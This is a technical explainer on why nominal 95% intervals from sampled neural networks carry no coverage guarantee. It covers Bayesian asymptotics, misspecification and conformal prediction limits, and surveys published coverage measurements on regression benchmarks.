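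Drawing extra samples doesn't always help much. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) added sampling to deep ensembles on 30 tabular classification datasets. The mini-batch microcanonical sampler improved the log-likelihood by 0.07 to 0.42%. For an older sampler, an extensive search found no settings that moved the weights without making the predictions worse. Gains in regression may differ, and they were much larger for the small regression networks in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*.

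One can also decide during sampling whether to continue. *Towards E-Value Based Stopping Rules for Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2026) treats each new sample as evidence in a running statistical test of whether the sampled ensemble beats the plain one. The test uses an e-value, which, unlike an ordinary p-value, remains valid however often it is checked. If no evidence of improvement appears, sampling can stop. A forecast that beats the plain ensemble's may still have the wrong coverage, so the rule helps limit computation but does not help choose the interval width.

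### Sampling only part of the network

**Last-layer sampling** keeps the inner layers of a trained network fixed and treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain. If φ(x) is the list of K values that the last hidden layer produces for input x, the prediction is wᵀφ(x). This is linear in w, so with a Gaussian prior of variance s₀² and a known noise variance σ², the posterior of w is exactly Gaussian, and

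V_model(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ/σ² + I/s₀²)⁻¹ φ(x)

Here Φ is the table of φ values for all training points. One pass gives the whole interval, and the extra storage is a K × K matrix, which has 262,144 entries when K = 512. One can also draw many final layers and reuse φ(x) for all of them, which is useful when the output isn't Gaussian.

The method leaves out all uncertainty about φ. Two mixes with the same φ(x) get the same interval, even if their recipes differ greatly. If the inner layers do not respond to an ingredient because it hardly varied in the training table, a mix with ten times the usual amount of it gets an interval as narrow as a familiar mix's.

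In **BatchEnsemble**, all members share one weight matrix W per layer. Each member k multiplies the layer's inputs by its own short vector r and the outputs by another vector s, and usually adds its own biases. A layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs has 1,024 shared weights, and each member adds 96 numbers, including biases. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026), a ten-member BatchEnsemble that predicted California house prices had 3,704 parameters, compared with 14,100 for a deep ensemble and 1,410 for a network with dropout. BatchEnsemble saves much more memory than arithmetic because every member still has to multiply its own scaled inputs by W, though a GPU can do this for all members in one operation.

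BatchEnsemble matched the deep ensemble's squared error on the house prices, but its log-likelihood was slightly worse. On ordinary test data, both had a model variance of 0.001 (with prices scaled from 0 to 1). On a test set that included unusual houses, BatchEnsemble's model variance rose to 0.073 and the deep ensemble's to 0.386, although their squared errors were similar. BatchEnsemble's shared weights seem to limit how much its members can disagree.

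Blørstad and colleagues also tested whether using BatchEnsemble in only the last few layers is enough. In a ten-layer network trained on an artificial function with many peaks, using it in fewer than eight layers gave significantly worse predictions and log-likelihood. Last-layer methods may have the same weakness, though this evidence comes from only one artificial function. For images, Blørstad and colleagues cite tests by Zamyatin and colleagues (2026) in which BatchEnsemble clearly did worse than deep ensembles. They suspect that the members can't differ enough because image networks already reuse the same weights across the picture, but they note that this doesn't explain a similar result for an ordinary feed-forward network.

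**Distillation** trains one network to imitate the pooled forecast of many. The new network can output μ̄, V_model and V_noise in one pass. Training it requires running all the original networks on a large set of inputs. Its outputs are only trustworthy near those inputs, because training doesn't ensure that V_model grows elsewhere as the original networks' disagreement would. Sommer and Rügamer use the word more broadly, to include choosing a small, well-weighted subset of the samples. This preserves the sampled networks' disagreement on new inputs, but a prediction still takes several passes. They regard distillation as the next important research problem for sampling.

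Large language models have billions of weights, so most users cannot keep many full copies. Sommer and Rügamer cite Duffield and colleagues (2025), who sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights in Meta's Llama 3. At two bytes per weight, ten samples of that part take about 4.4 GB, compared with 160 GB for ten full copies. Sampling improved a score for detecting unfamiliar text from 0.80 to 0.95 (1 is perfect), but made the model slightly worse at predicting English text, raising its loss from 4.20 to 4.40. Prediction still takes a lot of computation, because the model must repeat every calculation from the first sampled layer onward for each sample.

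## Why does the method carry no coverage guarantee?

Even if an engineer could draw unlimited samples from the exact posterior, the resulting 95% intervals would have guaranteed coverage only on average over many possible true functions. Their coverage for the one true function in the engineer's problem could be far from 95%.

### What Bayes does guarantee

The guarantee needs three assumptions. The true weights come from the prior, the data D follow the assumed model with those weights, and the engineer uses the exact posterior. Let C(D) be an interval for f(x) that holds 95% of the posterior probability. Then

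P{ f(x) ∈ C(D) } = E_D[ P{ f(x) ∈ C(D) | D } ] = E_D[ 0.95 ] = 0.95

The first step splits the probability by dataset, and the second uses Bayes' rule. Among all the cases that produce a particular dataset D, the true weights follow the posterior, so f(x) is inside C(D) in 95% of them. The same argument works for a new observation y, with the posterior predictive distribution in place of the posterior. It also works at every input x, even one far from the training data.

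This probability is taken over true functions as well as datasets. If a company had 1,000 concrete plants whose true functions varied exactly as the prior assumes, about 950 of them would have intervals that contain the truth. But a single plant's true function stays the same each time it repeats the experiment, so the calculation above does not establish the coverage for that plant.

A small example shows how large the difference can be. Let θ be an unknown number with prior N(0, 1), and let y be one observation of it with noise variance 1. The posterior is N(y/2, 1/2), so the 95% credible interval is y/2 ± 1.39. Writing y = θ + ε, the interval contains θ when

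|ε − θ| ≤ 2.77

The prediction interval for a second observation is y/2 ± 2.40. The coverage of both intervals depends on the true θ:

| True θ | Credible interval for θ | Prediction interval for the next observation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 97% |
| 1 | 96% | 95% |
| 2 | 78% | 89% |
| 3 | 41% | 79% |

Averaged over the prior, coverage is exactly 95% in each column. Coverage is poor at θ = 3 because the prior pulls the estimate halfway to zero, so the interval is centred on 1.5 on average. Values of θ beyond ±2 have a prior probability of only about 5%, so they hardly affect the average.

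A wider prior is safer in this example. With the prior N(0, 9), the credible interval becomes 0.9y ± 1.86, which is a third wider but covers θ 95% of the time when θ = 3 and 96% when θ = 0. An engineer who knows roughly how large θ could be can choose such a prior, but nobody has comparable knowledge about the weights of a neural network.

### How more data can help

With n observations instead of one, the credible interval in the example contains θ when

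|√n ε − θ| ≤ 1.96 √(n + 1)

where ε is again a standard Gaussian. At θ = 3, the coverage rises from 41% with one observation to 86% with ten and 94% with a hundred. The prior stays the same, but its pull on the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the width of the interval shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem generalises this. For a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, let θ̂ be an efficient estimate, such as the value with the highest likelihood. Let I be the Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about θ. For large n,

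given the data, θ is approximately N(θ̂, I⁻¹/n)

given the truth, θ̂ is approximately N(θ, I⁻¹/n)

The first line describes the posterior and the second describes repeated experiments. The two distributions have the same variance, so θ̂ ± 1.96/√(nI) is a 95% credible interval and, approximately, a 95% confidence interval. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) adds that the prior must give some probability to the neighbourhood of every possible θ. Apart from that, the choice of prior no longer matters.

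The Bernstein–von Mises theorem would justify intervals from posterior samples if neural networks met its conditions. It requires a fixed number of parameters that the data can determine, a correct model and a likelihood that changes smoothly with the parameters.

### Too many weights

A network with eight inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units has 3,051 weights and biases, about three times the number of rows in the concrete table. People also tend to use larger networks when they have more data, so the number of weights doesn't stay fixed while n grows.

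The data also can't identify many of the weights. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves the function unchanged, which is harmless for prediction. The problem is more serious if part of a network computes a·tanh(bx) and the true a is zero, because the data then contain no information about b. As a result, the Fisher information matrix has no inverse and the variance in the theorem doesn't exist. Units of the form max(0, z) have a kink, which breaks the smoothness condition.

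The coverage problem in the small example can persist at any sample size if the data never outweigh the prior. Lee, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR*, compare n observations with mean θ to n observations with mean h/√n, both with variance 1. In the second case, each observation carries less signal as n grows. The rescaled average √n ȳ has the distribution N(h, 1) for every n, so the whole dataset is only as informative about h as one observation with mean h and variance 1. With the prior N(0, 1) and a true h of 3, the credible interval covers h 41% of the time at every n.

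Lee and colleagues then study linear regression in which neither the data nor the prior dominates, and derive the coverage of credible intervals for the average response at a new input. The coverage equals the nominal level if the true coefficients come from the assumed prior, and they also give a formula for when the coefficients come from a different prior. So the guarantee again holds on average over the prior, and it depends on that prior no matter how much data there is.

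Fisher and Marzouk found something similar in their two-layer networks. Under their prior built around good solutions, the variance of the forecasts rose when the numbers of inputs, hidden units and training points all increased in proportion. They suggest that even the full Bayesian forecast may be poorly calibrated.

### A wrong model

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, asked what happens if no parameter value gives the true distribution. The posterior still becomes approximately Gaussian, but it gathers around the value θ* whose distribution is closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its variance is also wrong as a measure of error. In the notation of *Variational bagging* (2025),

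variance of the posterior: V⁻¹/n

variance of the estimate over repeated experiments: V⁻¹ D V⁻¹/n

V is the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood at θ*, and D is the variance of its gradient across data points. If the model is correct, V and D are equal, and so are the two variances.

Suppose we estimate an average strength and assume a noise standard deviation of 1 MPa when it is really 2. Then V = 1 and D = 4, so the estimate's real standard error is twice the posterior standard deviation. The nominal 95% credible interval covers the true average only 67% of the time, and more data does not change this. If the noise standard deviation is really 0.5 MPa, the interval covers it more than 99.9% of the time. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) confirms for a wider class of models that coverage can be either too low or too high.

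A network that learns its noise variance would avoid this mistake, but not others. Suppose the lab crushed four blocks from each batch, and blocks from the same batch share the same deviation. The learned noise variance is then correct, but the 1,000 rows contain only as much information as 250 independent ones, so the interval for f(x) again covers 67%. The prediction interval for a block from a new batch is hardly affected, because most of its width is noise.

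A larger error arises when the model cannot represent f. The posterior then concentrates on the nearest function the model can represent. At inputs where that function differs from f, the coverage of the range for f(x) falls to zero as the data accumulate. Wang and Blei prove in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that the variational posterior centres on the same function, so the variational approximation does not remove the error.

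A more flexible model, such as a bigger network, may not fix the problem. Fisher and Marzouk point out that many members of a very flexible family can fit the training data perfectly, so the choice between them depends on the prior. A small network may make confident but wrong predictions, while a large network's predictions may depend on its prior however much data there is. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies only if the model is large enough to contain the truth and small enough for the data to determine it, and no one knows whether such a network exists for real data.

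### Infinitely many parameters

A network that grows with the data behaves more like a model with infinitely many parameters. Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, gave examples in which credible sets lack good coverage, even in the simplest models of this kind. Cox (1993) had reported poor coverage in nonparametric regression.

Suppose we write f as a sum of waves of increasing frequency, where θᵢ is the size of the i-th wave. Assume that n data points reveal each θᵢ with an error variance of 1/n, and that the prior variance of θᵢ shrinks as i grows, because most people expect smooth functions. The data then mostly determine the estimates for low-frequency waves, and the prior mostly determines those for very high-frequency waves. In between, there is always a wave whose prior variance is about 1/n, and estimating its size is the same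 problem as the small N(0, 1) example in different units. If its true size is three prior standard deviations, its credible interval covers that value 41% of the time. With more data, the problem still occurs, but at a higher frequency.

For a whole function, coverage depends on whether the function is smoother or rougher than the prior assumes. *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets* (2013) summarises earlier results showing that coverage is typically good if the prior favours functions rougher than the true one. If the prior favours smoother functions, the credible sets can be far too small and their coverage can be zero. In the small example, too, the wide prior was the safe one.

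Coverage can also go to zero when the interval is for a single number. *Nonparametric Bayesian analysis of the compound Poisson prior for support boundary recovery* (2018) considers a prior on step functions when the true function is the straight line f(x) = x, whose average between 0 and 1 is 1/2. As the data grow, the credible interval for that average shrinks at the rate the theory predicts for the posterior, but the probability that it contains 1/2 goes to zero. Restoring coverage would require multiplying the interval's width by a factor that grows without limit.

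The usual fix is to widen the intervals, and the factor needed is often much smaller. *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016) proves good coverage for several classical models, including regression, after multiplying the credible set's radius by a factor of order √log n. Ignoring an unspecified constant, this factor is about 2.6 for 1,000 points.

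### A coverage theorem for some networks

Franssen and Szabó (2022) prove a result of this kind for neural networks in *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks*. Their method modifies last-layer sampling in two ways. It trains the network on one part of the data and computes the posterior of the last layer's weights from the other part. It also takes the ball around the posterior mean that holds 95% of the posterior probability and multiplies its radius by a constant times log³ n.

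For large n, the enlarged ball contains the true function with probability as close to 1 as desired, provided the constant is large enough. The ball is also nearly as small as possible, apart from the logarithmic factor.

The theorem assumes that the engineer knows the noise variance and the smoothness of f, that most of the network's weights are zero, and that training comes close to the best possible fit. It also assumes that the outputs of the last hidden layer are nearly orthogonal, which roughly means that none of them duplicates the others. Franssen and Szabó explain this last condition with the example of adding a layer that contains a single unit. The predictions can stay exactly the same, but only one weight is then uncertain, so the credible ball is much too small. The same problem can affect other last-layer methods, because two networks with identical predictions can have very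 different intervals.

In simulations they dropped several of these conditions and trained ordinary dense networks on two artificial functions of one input. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and counted how often the nominal 95% ball contained the true function:

| Function | Radius multiplied by | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First | √log n | 89% | 85% | 93% |
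| First | log n | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Second | √log n | 83% | 74% | 0.3% |
| Second | log n | 93% | 100% | 100% |

The plain Bayesian ball never contained the truth, which was on average at least twice the ball's radius from its centre. Multiplying the radius by log n, between 7 and 11 here, was enough to cover the truth, but it made the largest balls wider than 95% coverage requires. The theorem's factor, log³ n, is 330 for 1,000 points, before including its constant. So at realistic sample sizes the theorem is too loose for choosing a width, though it shows that a suitable width exists for these networks.

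The ball also contains whole functions, chosen by their average distance from its centre. The true function can lie inside the ball but be far from the centre at a particular x, so the theorem doesn't provide an interval for one concrete mix. Franssen and Szabó describe Wang and Ročková's (2020) work on sparse networks as covering only parametric or semiparametric aspects, not the whole function. They knew of no other coverage proof for the whole function.

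### What each assumption contributes

The usual methods add two more sources of error. The sampled networks rarely come from the exact posterior, and moment matching replaces their pooled forecast with a single Gaussian. In the small example, if an approximate posterior has the right centre but half the variance of the exact one, the coverage averaged over the prior falls from 95% to 83%.

The table lists the assumptions behind a nominal 95% interval and gives one example of what happens when each one does not hold. The first four examples involve a single unknown number.

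| Assumption | What it contributes | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The prior matches how true values arise | 95% on average over true values | 62% if their standard deviation is 3 instead of 1 |
| The model is correct | The right centre and width in large samples | 67% if the noise standard deviation is twice the assumed one |
| The data overwhelm the prior | About 95% at each true value | 41% at a true value of 3 |
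| The samples come from the posterior | The computed interval is the Bayesian one | 83% on average if the variance is half what it should be |
| The pooled forecast is Gaussian | 1.96 is the right multiplier | Anything from 74% to 100% of the forecast's own probability |

These errors can also cancel, as when an approximation that is too wide makes up for a prior that is too narrow. A test on real data may therefore show 95% coverage even though several assumptions are false, and the errors may stop cancelling if the data or the settings change. A distribution shift that alters f breaks the second assumption too, because the old data came from a different function.

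### No method can cover every input for every distribution

It is natural to ask for a method that avoids all these assumptions. For marginal coverage one exists, since conformal prediction needs only exchangeable data. For conditional coverage, which means 95% at each particular x, none can exist that also gives useful intervals. Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved the original results. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, give a short proof, whose idea is as follows:

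1. Pick a recipe x₀. If the amounts of the ingredients vary continuously, the probability that a training row matches x₀ exactly is zero.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to ours, except that mixes with exactly the recipe x₀ always have a strength of 90 MPa.
3. Training tables from the two worlds look the same, because neither contains x₀. The method therefore returns the same intervals at x₀, with the same probabilities, in both worlds.
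4. The guarantee has to hold in the second world, so the interval at x₀ must contain 90 MPa at least 95% of the time. By step 3, it must also do so in ours.
5. The same argument works for 5 MPa, 50 MPa or any other value.

The interval therefore contains each possible strength at least 95% of the time. If strengths can lie anywhere between 0 and 100 MPa, its average length is at least 95 MPa. If strengths have no upper limit, its average length is infinite.

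The argument still holds if we replace the single recipe, which has zero probability, with a tiny region of recipes that has positive probability. Suppose a new mix falls in the region with a probability of one in a million, and the table has 1,000 rows. The chance that any row falls in the region is at most 0.1%, so the two worlds produce different tables at most 0.1% of the time. The interval must still contain 90 MPa at least 94.9% of the time.

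An engineer would find the second world absurd, knowing that strength doesn't jump to 90 MPa at one exact recipe, but ruling it out requires an assumption, such as smoothness. Lei and Wasserman show that under such conditions their prediction bands approach conditional coverage as the sample grows. A Bayesian prior over smooth functions rules out the jump by giving it zero probability. *Conformal Prediction* (2020) notes that exact conditional coverage is still possible if one knows the true distribution or is willing to postulate one, or at an input that recurs with positive probability, because repeated measurements are then available.

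A slightly weaker requirement is hardly easier to meet. Barber and colleagues considered requiring at least 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of all inputs. Intervals with 99.5% marginal coverage meet this requirement, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, they amount to at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better. For Gaussian errors with constant variance, 99.5% intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals. If the groups can be as small as 1% of the inputs, the intervals must be 78% wider. The requirement becomes manageable only if it applies to a limited collection of groups listed in advance, such as age bands for patients.

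A coverage guarantee is even harder to get for the true function f. Lei and Wasserman note that no useful confidence band for f is valid for every distribution. Nobody can observe f directly, so any guarantee for the range μ̄ ± 1.96 √V_model depends on assumptions about f and the noise.

The textbook interval for linear regression shows what strong assumptions can achieve. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that, if those assumptions hold, it covers exactly 95% at every x and not only on average. The error of the prediction, divided by its estimated standard deviation, follows the same t distribution whatever the true coefficients are. In the small Bayesian example, by contrast, the error depends on θ because of the pull toward zero. The possibilities line up as follows:

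| Method | Inputs covered at 95% | True distributions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes with the right prior and model | Every input | On average over the prior |
| Textbook linear regression | Every input | Every linear relationship with constant Gaussian noise |
| Conformal prediction | On average over inputs | Every distribution, if the data are exchangeable |
| No method with useful intervals | Every input | Every distribution |

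Intervals from sampled networks aim at the first row, but without the right prior, the right model or exact samples.

### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians would say coverage is the wrong criterion, because it averages over datasets that never occurred and the engineer has only one dataset. Deliu and Liseo connect the Bayesian view to the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence the data provide about θ is in the likelihood of the observed data.

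Suppose an instrument reads either θ − 1 or θ + 1 with equal probability, and we take two readings. If they differ, we report the midpoint, which is certainly θ. If they agree, we subtract 1 and report the result, which is right half the time. The procedure is right 75% of the time in the long run, but someone who has just seen the readings 4 and 6 knows that θ is 5, and someone who has seen 6 twice has no reason to be 75% sure that θ is 5. Neither should quote the long-run figure as their confidence in the answer. Similarly, the program described earlier, which returns the whole number line 19 times out of 20 and otherwise an empty interval, has exact 95% coverage, but its empty intervals are certainly wrong.

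The examples show that good coverage is not enough. A frequentist can agree and still require good coverage, because the probability given the data is only as good as the prior and the model behind it. Everyone accepts the model in the instrument example. In a neural network, the 95% probability depends on assumptions such as independent Gaussian weights, which people usually choose for convenience. An engineer who doesn't share those assumptions has no reason to trust the 95% figure.

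Jaber, Blot and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees*, ran into this problem with a Gaussian process that imitates a slow simulator of clogging in the steam generators of nuclear reactors. Its credible intervals make sense only if a Gaussian process with the chosen prior describes the simulator well, an assumption they say is not always appropriate. They added conformal prediction to get marginal coverage without that assumption. Their simulator is a single fixed function, so an average over many functions drawn from a prior would have been of little use for checking it.

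When errors would harm other people, institutions often favour frequentist standards. Deliu and Liseo mention clinical trials monitored by the US Food and Drug Administration, which must control long-run error rates explicitly even if their design is Bayesian. They also say the Bayesian approach is hard to replace in official statistics for small areas, where there are often few observations per area and a hierarchical model lets each area borrow information from the others. They favour combining the two, using Bayesian modelling to make the intervals informative and a frequentist check on how often they are right. This seems sensible for sampled networks, since the posterior can help decide where intervals should be wide, but only measured outcomes can show whether the intervals achieve their stated 95% coverage.

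## How often do the intervals contain the truth on data like the training data?

In published tests on data like the training data, nominal 95% intervals from sampled networks have contained between 3% and 99% of the observed values. Many of the low figures are explained by missing noise terms, and others probably by overfitted noise estimates. Coverage also depends on the dataset and on which rows were in the training set, so good coverage on one dataset is weak evidence of good coverage on another.

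### What one test set can show

The usual test is to hold out some of the data and count how many of the held-out values lie inside their intervals. If the true coverage is c and the n test points are independent, the share inside has a standard error of

√(c(1 − c)/n)

For coverage c = 0.95 and n = 100 independent test points, the standard error of the measured coverage is 2.2 percentage points. Reducing it to half a point takes 1,900 test points. Related test points, such as Chavare's 505 time steps from five crash simulations, contain less information than the same number of independent points, so the standard error is larger.

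The formula treats the trained network as fixed, but a different training set would have given different intervals. In their 2021 paper on evaluation, Sluijterman and colleagues measured this effect with a straight-line model, for which the textbook interval is exact. They fitted the line to 25 simulated points, built 80% prediction intervals, counted how many of 500 test points fell inside, and repeated the whole experiment 500 times. The share inside ranged from 58% to 92%, although sampling the test points adds a standard error of only 1.8 percentage points. Much of the remaining variation comes from the estimated noise level, which is typically off by about 15% with 25 training points. An interval that is 15% too narrow covers roughly 74%.

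Coverage can be even more erratic when the intervals are for f(x). Suppose the true function is f(x) = ax and we compute a 95% confidence interval for the slope a. If that interval contains the true slope, the resulting intervals for f(x) contain the true value at every x. Otherwise, they miss it everywhere except at x = 0. A perfect method therefore has 100% coverage on 95% of datasets and 0% on the others.

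An engineer who has trained one network can use a held-out set to estimate how often its prediction intervals will contain the true value for new mixes from the same source, subject to the sampling error above. Sluijterman and colleagues conclude that nobody can test coverage on a single dataset. That is right for comparing how methods perform over many possible training sets, but it seems too strong for judging one trained network.

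However, a held-out set can't show coverage at each input, because a typical recipe has only one test block, which is either inside its interval or not. Grouping the test points helps, but estimating coverage in ten groups with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points per group takes 1,000 test points in total.

Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, compared the coverage measured from one training set with two averages over 500 simulated training sets, one over all test inputs and one at each input separately. In one comparison, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that adds random noise to ordinary small-batch training steps, had average coverage far below the 95% target. But its coverage varied so much between training sets that a test using only one had a good chance of giving a result close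 to 95%.

Nobody can draw 500 fresh training sets from a real source, so Staber and Da Veiga suggest resampling the available one with the bootstrap. Networks trained on resampled rows predict less accurately, so this method would measure the coverage of somewhat worse networks.

### Testing against a known truth

With simulated data, a researcher knows f and can draw as many training sets as needed. Sluijterman and colleagues recommend this test:

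1. Choose a true function f(x) and a true noise standard deviation σ(x), and fix the test inputs.
2. Simulate a training set, train the network and compute the interval from L to R at every test input. Repeat this 100 times.
3. At each input, average the probability that a new y falls inside the interval. For Gaussian noise this probability is Φ((R − f)/σ) − Φ((L − f)/σ), so there is no need to simulate y.
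4. Average the squared gap between these coverages and the nominal level over all test inputs.

One experiment compared two methods on data whose noise varied with x. The first trained 50 networks on resampled data and used one noise estimate for all inputs. The second was MC dropout with learned dropout rates and a learned noise variance for each input. Across all test points, the resampled networks' 90% intervals had coverage slightly closer to 90%. At individual inputs, however, their coverage was typically off by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 3 for dropout.

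A method can also score better on a test set while giving a worse interval for f(x). In another simulation, most training inputs lay in two clusters. Dropout's 80% prediction intervals contained 83% of the test points, against 75% for the resampled networks, and dropout also had the better log-likelihood. But between the clusters, where data were scarce, dropout's interval for f(x) was narrow, while the interval from the resampled networks widened as it should.

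For a more realistic case, Sluijterman and colleagues used random forests to simulate the Boston housing data, as in their tests of bootstrapped ensembles. Both methods had overall coverage fairly close to 80% in most simulations, but at almost every input the intervals were too wide or too narrow, and their coverage was typically off by 16 to 18 points. Splitting a very large real dataset into 100 training sets and a test set avoids the need to choose a true function f, but f is then unknown, so only prediction intervals can be tested.

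Staber and Da Veiga found that coverage depended heavily on the step size of the training or sampling algorithm. In their first problem, at the step size that gave the most accurate predictions, nominal 95% intervals had coverage of 88% for deep ensembles, 71% for SGLD and 3% for SWAG. At the step size that brought coverage closest to the target, coverage was 95%, 97% and 20%. MC dropout reached 83–85% at best with dropout rates between 0.1 and 0.3, and a Laplace approximation reached 99%. The SWAG intervals probably left out the noise, since their coverage was only 3% even though the predictions were nearly perfect.

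### How much of the shortfall is missing noise?

Kompa and colleagues measured coverage on nine public regression datasets, with 20 splits of each into training and test data. For ensembles, they trained 40 networks and took the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the predictions as the limits of the interval. For MC dropout, they ran 200 passes and discarded the highest and lowest 2.5%. For variational inference and Gaussian processes, they calculated the interval from the approximate variance. The coverage of their nominal 95% intervals was as follows:

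| Dataset | Ensemble | MC dropout | Variational inference | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht resistance | 92% | 39% | 98% | 97% |
| Energy use of buildings | 87% | 80% | 98% | 89% |
| Naval propulsion | 80% | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 67% | 80% | 96% | 97% |
| Boston housing | 59% | 60% | 94% | 98% |
| Concrete | 59% | 73% | 96% | 97% |
| Protein structure | 41% | 38% | 96% | 96% |
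| Power plant | 40% | 43% | 96% | 96% |
| Wine ratings | 39% | 36% | 91% | 95% |
| Average | 63% | 60% | 96% | 96% |

Two variants that need less computation treated only the last layer as random. Intervals from last-layer dropout contained the true value 18% of the time on average, while those from last-layer variational inference contained it 96% of the time. The latter were also about a sixth narrower than the intervals from full variational inference.

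The ensemble and dropout intervals that Kompa and colleagues describe as overconfident appear to be ranges for f(x), not for y. Their description of the method mentions no noise term, and quantiles of the networks' mean predictions leave out the noise in y. The widths of the intervals support this reading. On the concrete data, the ensemble's intervals were on average 0.48 standard deviations of the training targets wide. The standard deviation of strength in that table is about 17 MPa, so the intervals were about ±4 MPa, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2 MPa between networks. That is close to the 2.5 MPa of training randomness in Sluijterman and colleagues' simulation of the same table. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 5.2 MPa, as in the earlier concrete example, would widen the intervals to ±11 MPa. Full variational inference gave about ±13 MPa and covered 96%.

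The differences between datasets support the same explanation. The targets in the energy and naval data came from computer simulations, so they contain little or no noise, and the ensemble did fairly well on both. It did worst on the wine data, where the targets are tasters' ratings. But missing noise can't be the whole explanation, because dropout's intervals contained 39% of the targets on the yacht data, while the ensemble's contained 92%.

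Estimating the quantiles from only 40 networks lowers the ensemble's coverage by a few more points. Discarding 2.5% of the networks at each end means discarding one, so the interval runs from the second-lowest to the second-highest prediction. A 41st network's prediction would fall inside that range only 37 times out of 41, or about 90% of the time.

Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) made a more direct comparison in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*. They tested nominal 90% intervals on ten datasets, each with 50 random splits, and included MC dropout with and without a learned noise variance. The version without the noise variance did not reach even approximately 90% coverage, and neither did the other version when its noise variance was removed.

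Even for methods that model the noise, Dewolf and colleagues found large differences in coverage between datasets, with some intervals too narrow and others too wide. They then held out half of the training data and used it to adjust the widths with conformal prediction, which brought the coverage of every method close to 90%. This left less data for training, so where the original intervals already had about the right coverage, they tended to be narrower than the adjusted ones. Holding out only a quarter of the data made the adjusted intervals 7% narrower on average without a significant change in coverage.

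A network's intervals can also have correct coverage even if it has learned little. On a table of Tennessee pupils' test scores, the intervals were only slightly narrower than the range you would get by ignoring the inputs and using the middle 90% of the scores for every pupil.

### Shortfalls that remain with a noise term

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, gave every network a second output for the noise variance and still found coverage well below nominal. For each of five datasets, they drew 50 random training sets of each size, from 30 rows up to 500 where the table was large enough, and always tested on the same held-out 30% of the rows. The table gives the average coverage of their nominal 90% intervals at the largest training size:

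| Dataset (training rows) | Single network | Deep ensemble | MC dropout | Variational inference | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data (500) | 4% | 56% | 84% | 77% | 87% |
| Energy (200) | 2% | 81% | 92% | 86% | 92% |
| Kin8nm (500) | 20% | 69% | 85% | 72% | 90% |
| Concrete (500) | 11% | 39% | 59% | 55% | 59% |
| Yacht (100) | 0% | 89% | 76% | 80% | 71% |

The intervals in the single-network column rely entirely on the learned noise variance, which collapsed during training. The networks trained for a fixed 500 passes through at most 500 rows, which was probably long enough to overfit the noise. In a deep ensemble of such networks, almost all of the interval's width comes from disagreement between members. Dropout makes it harder to memorise the training points, which may be why it had higher coverage on four of the five datasets. Dewolf and colleagues limited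 training to 100 passes, and their noise estimates seem not to have collapsed.

On the artificial data, dropout's coverage rose from 60% with 30 training rows to 84% with 500, but the ensemble's fell from 60% to 56%.

The concrete and yacht rows of the table are doubtful as tests on data like the training data. If the data were exchangeable, conformal prediction would cover at least 90% on average, and 59% is much too low to be chance over 50 training sets. A systematic difference between the held-out rows and the rest is a more likely explanation than the one Zhan and colleagues give, which is that the performance of conformal prediction varies between datasets. For the artificial data, they held out the last 30% of the rows. If they did the same with the real tables, any grouping of similar rows would have made the test set different from the training set. Dewolf and colleagues split the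 concrete table at random and got conformal coverage near 90%.

Coverage varied widely between training sets when data were scarce. With 50 artificial training rows, dropout intervals contained the truth 69% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between training sets. The standard deviation for SWAG was 17 points, even after Zhan and colleagues excluded the runs that failed to converge. With 500 rows, it was 1 point for dropout and 10 for SWAG. The test set never changed, so all of this variation comes from the choice of training rows and the randomness of training.

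Comparisons between methods are just as unstable. Zhan and colleagues ranked methods by the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the squared distance between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step at the observed value, so lower is better. They estimated the probability that dropout has a better average score than the ensemble. On the artificial data, this probability rose from 1% with 30 training rows to 100% with 50. On the energy data, it fell from 100% with 50 rows to 2% with 200.

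A single experiment can easily rank the worse method first, even when the other is clearly better on average. With 50 rows of artificial data, Zhan and colleagues were practically certain that dropout had the better average score, but estimated that it would score better in only 72% of new experiments.

### Intervals that are too wide

Gaussian noise estimates can also make intervals too wide. Two of the datasets Dewolf and colleagues used count responses to Facebook and blog posts, where a few posts get far more responses than the rest. On these data, networks with a learned noise variance, including deep ensembles, gave intervals about a hundred times as wide as those of other methods. Discarding the most extreme posts narrowed the intervals sharply. Dewolf and colleagues considered the widths nonsensical for the comparison, but suggested that a very wide interval may be reasonable where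 a network has almost no information about such outliers.

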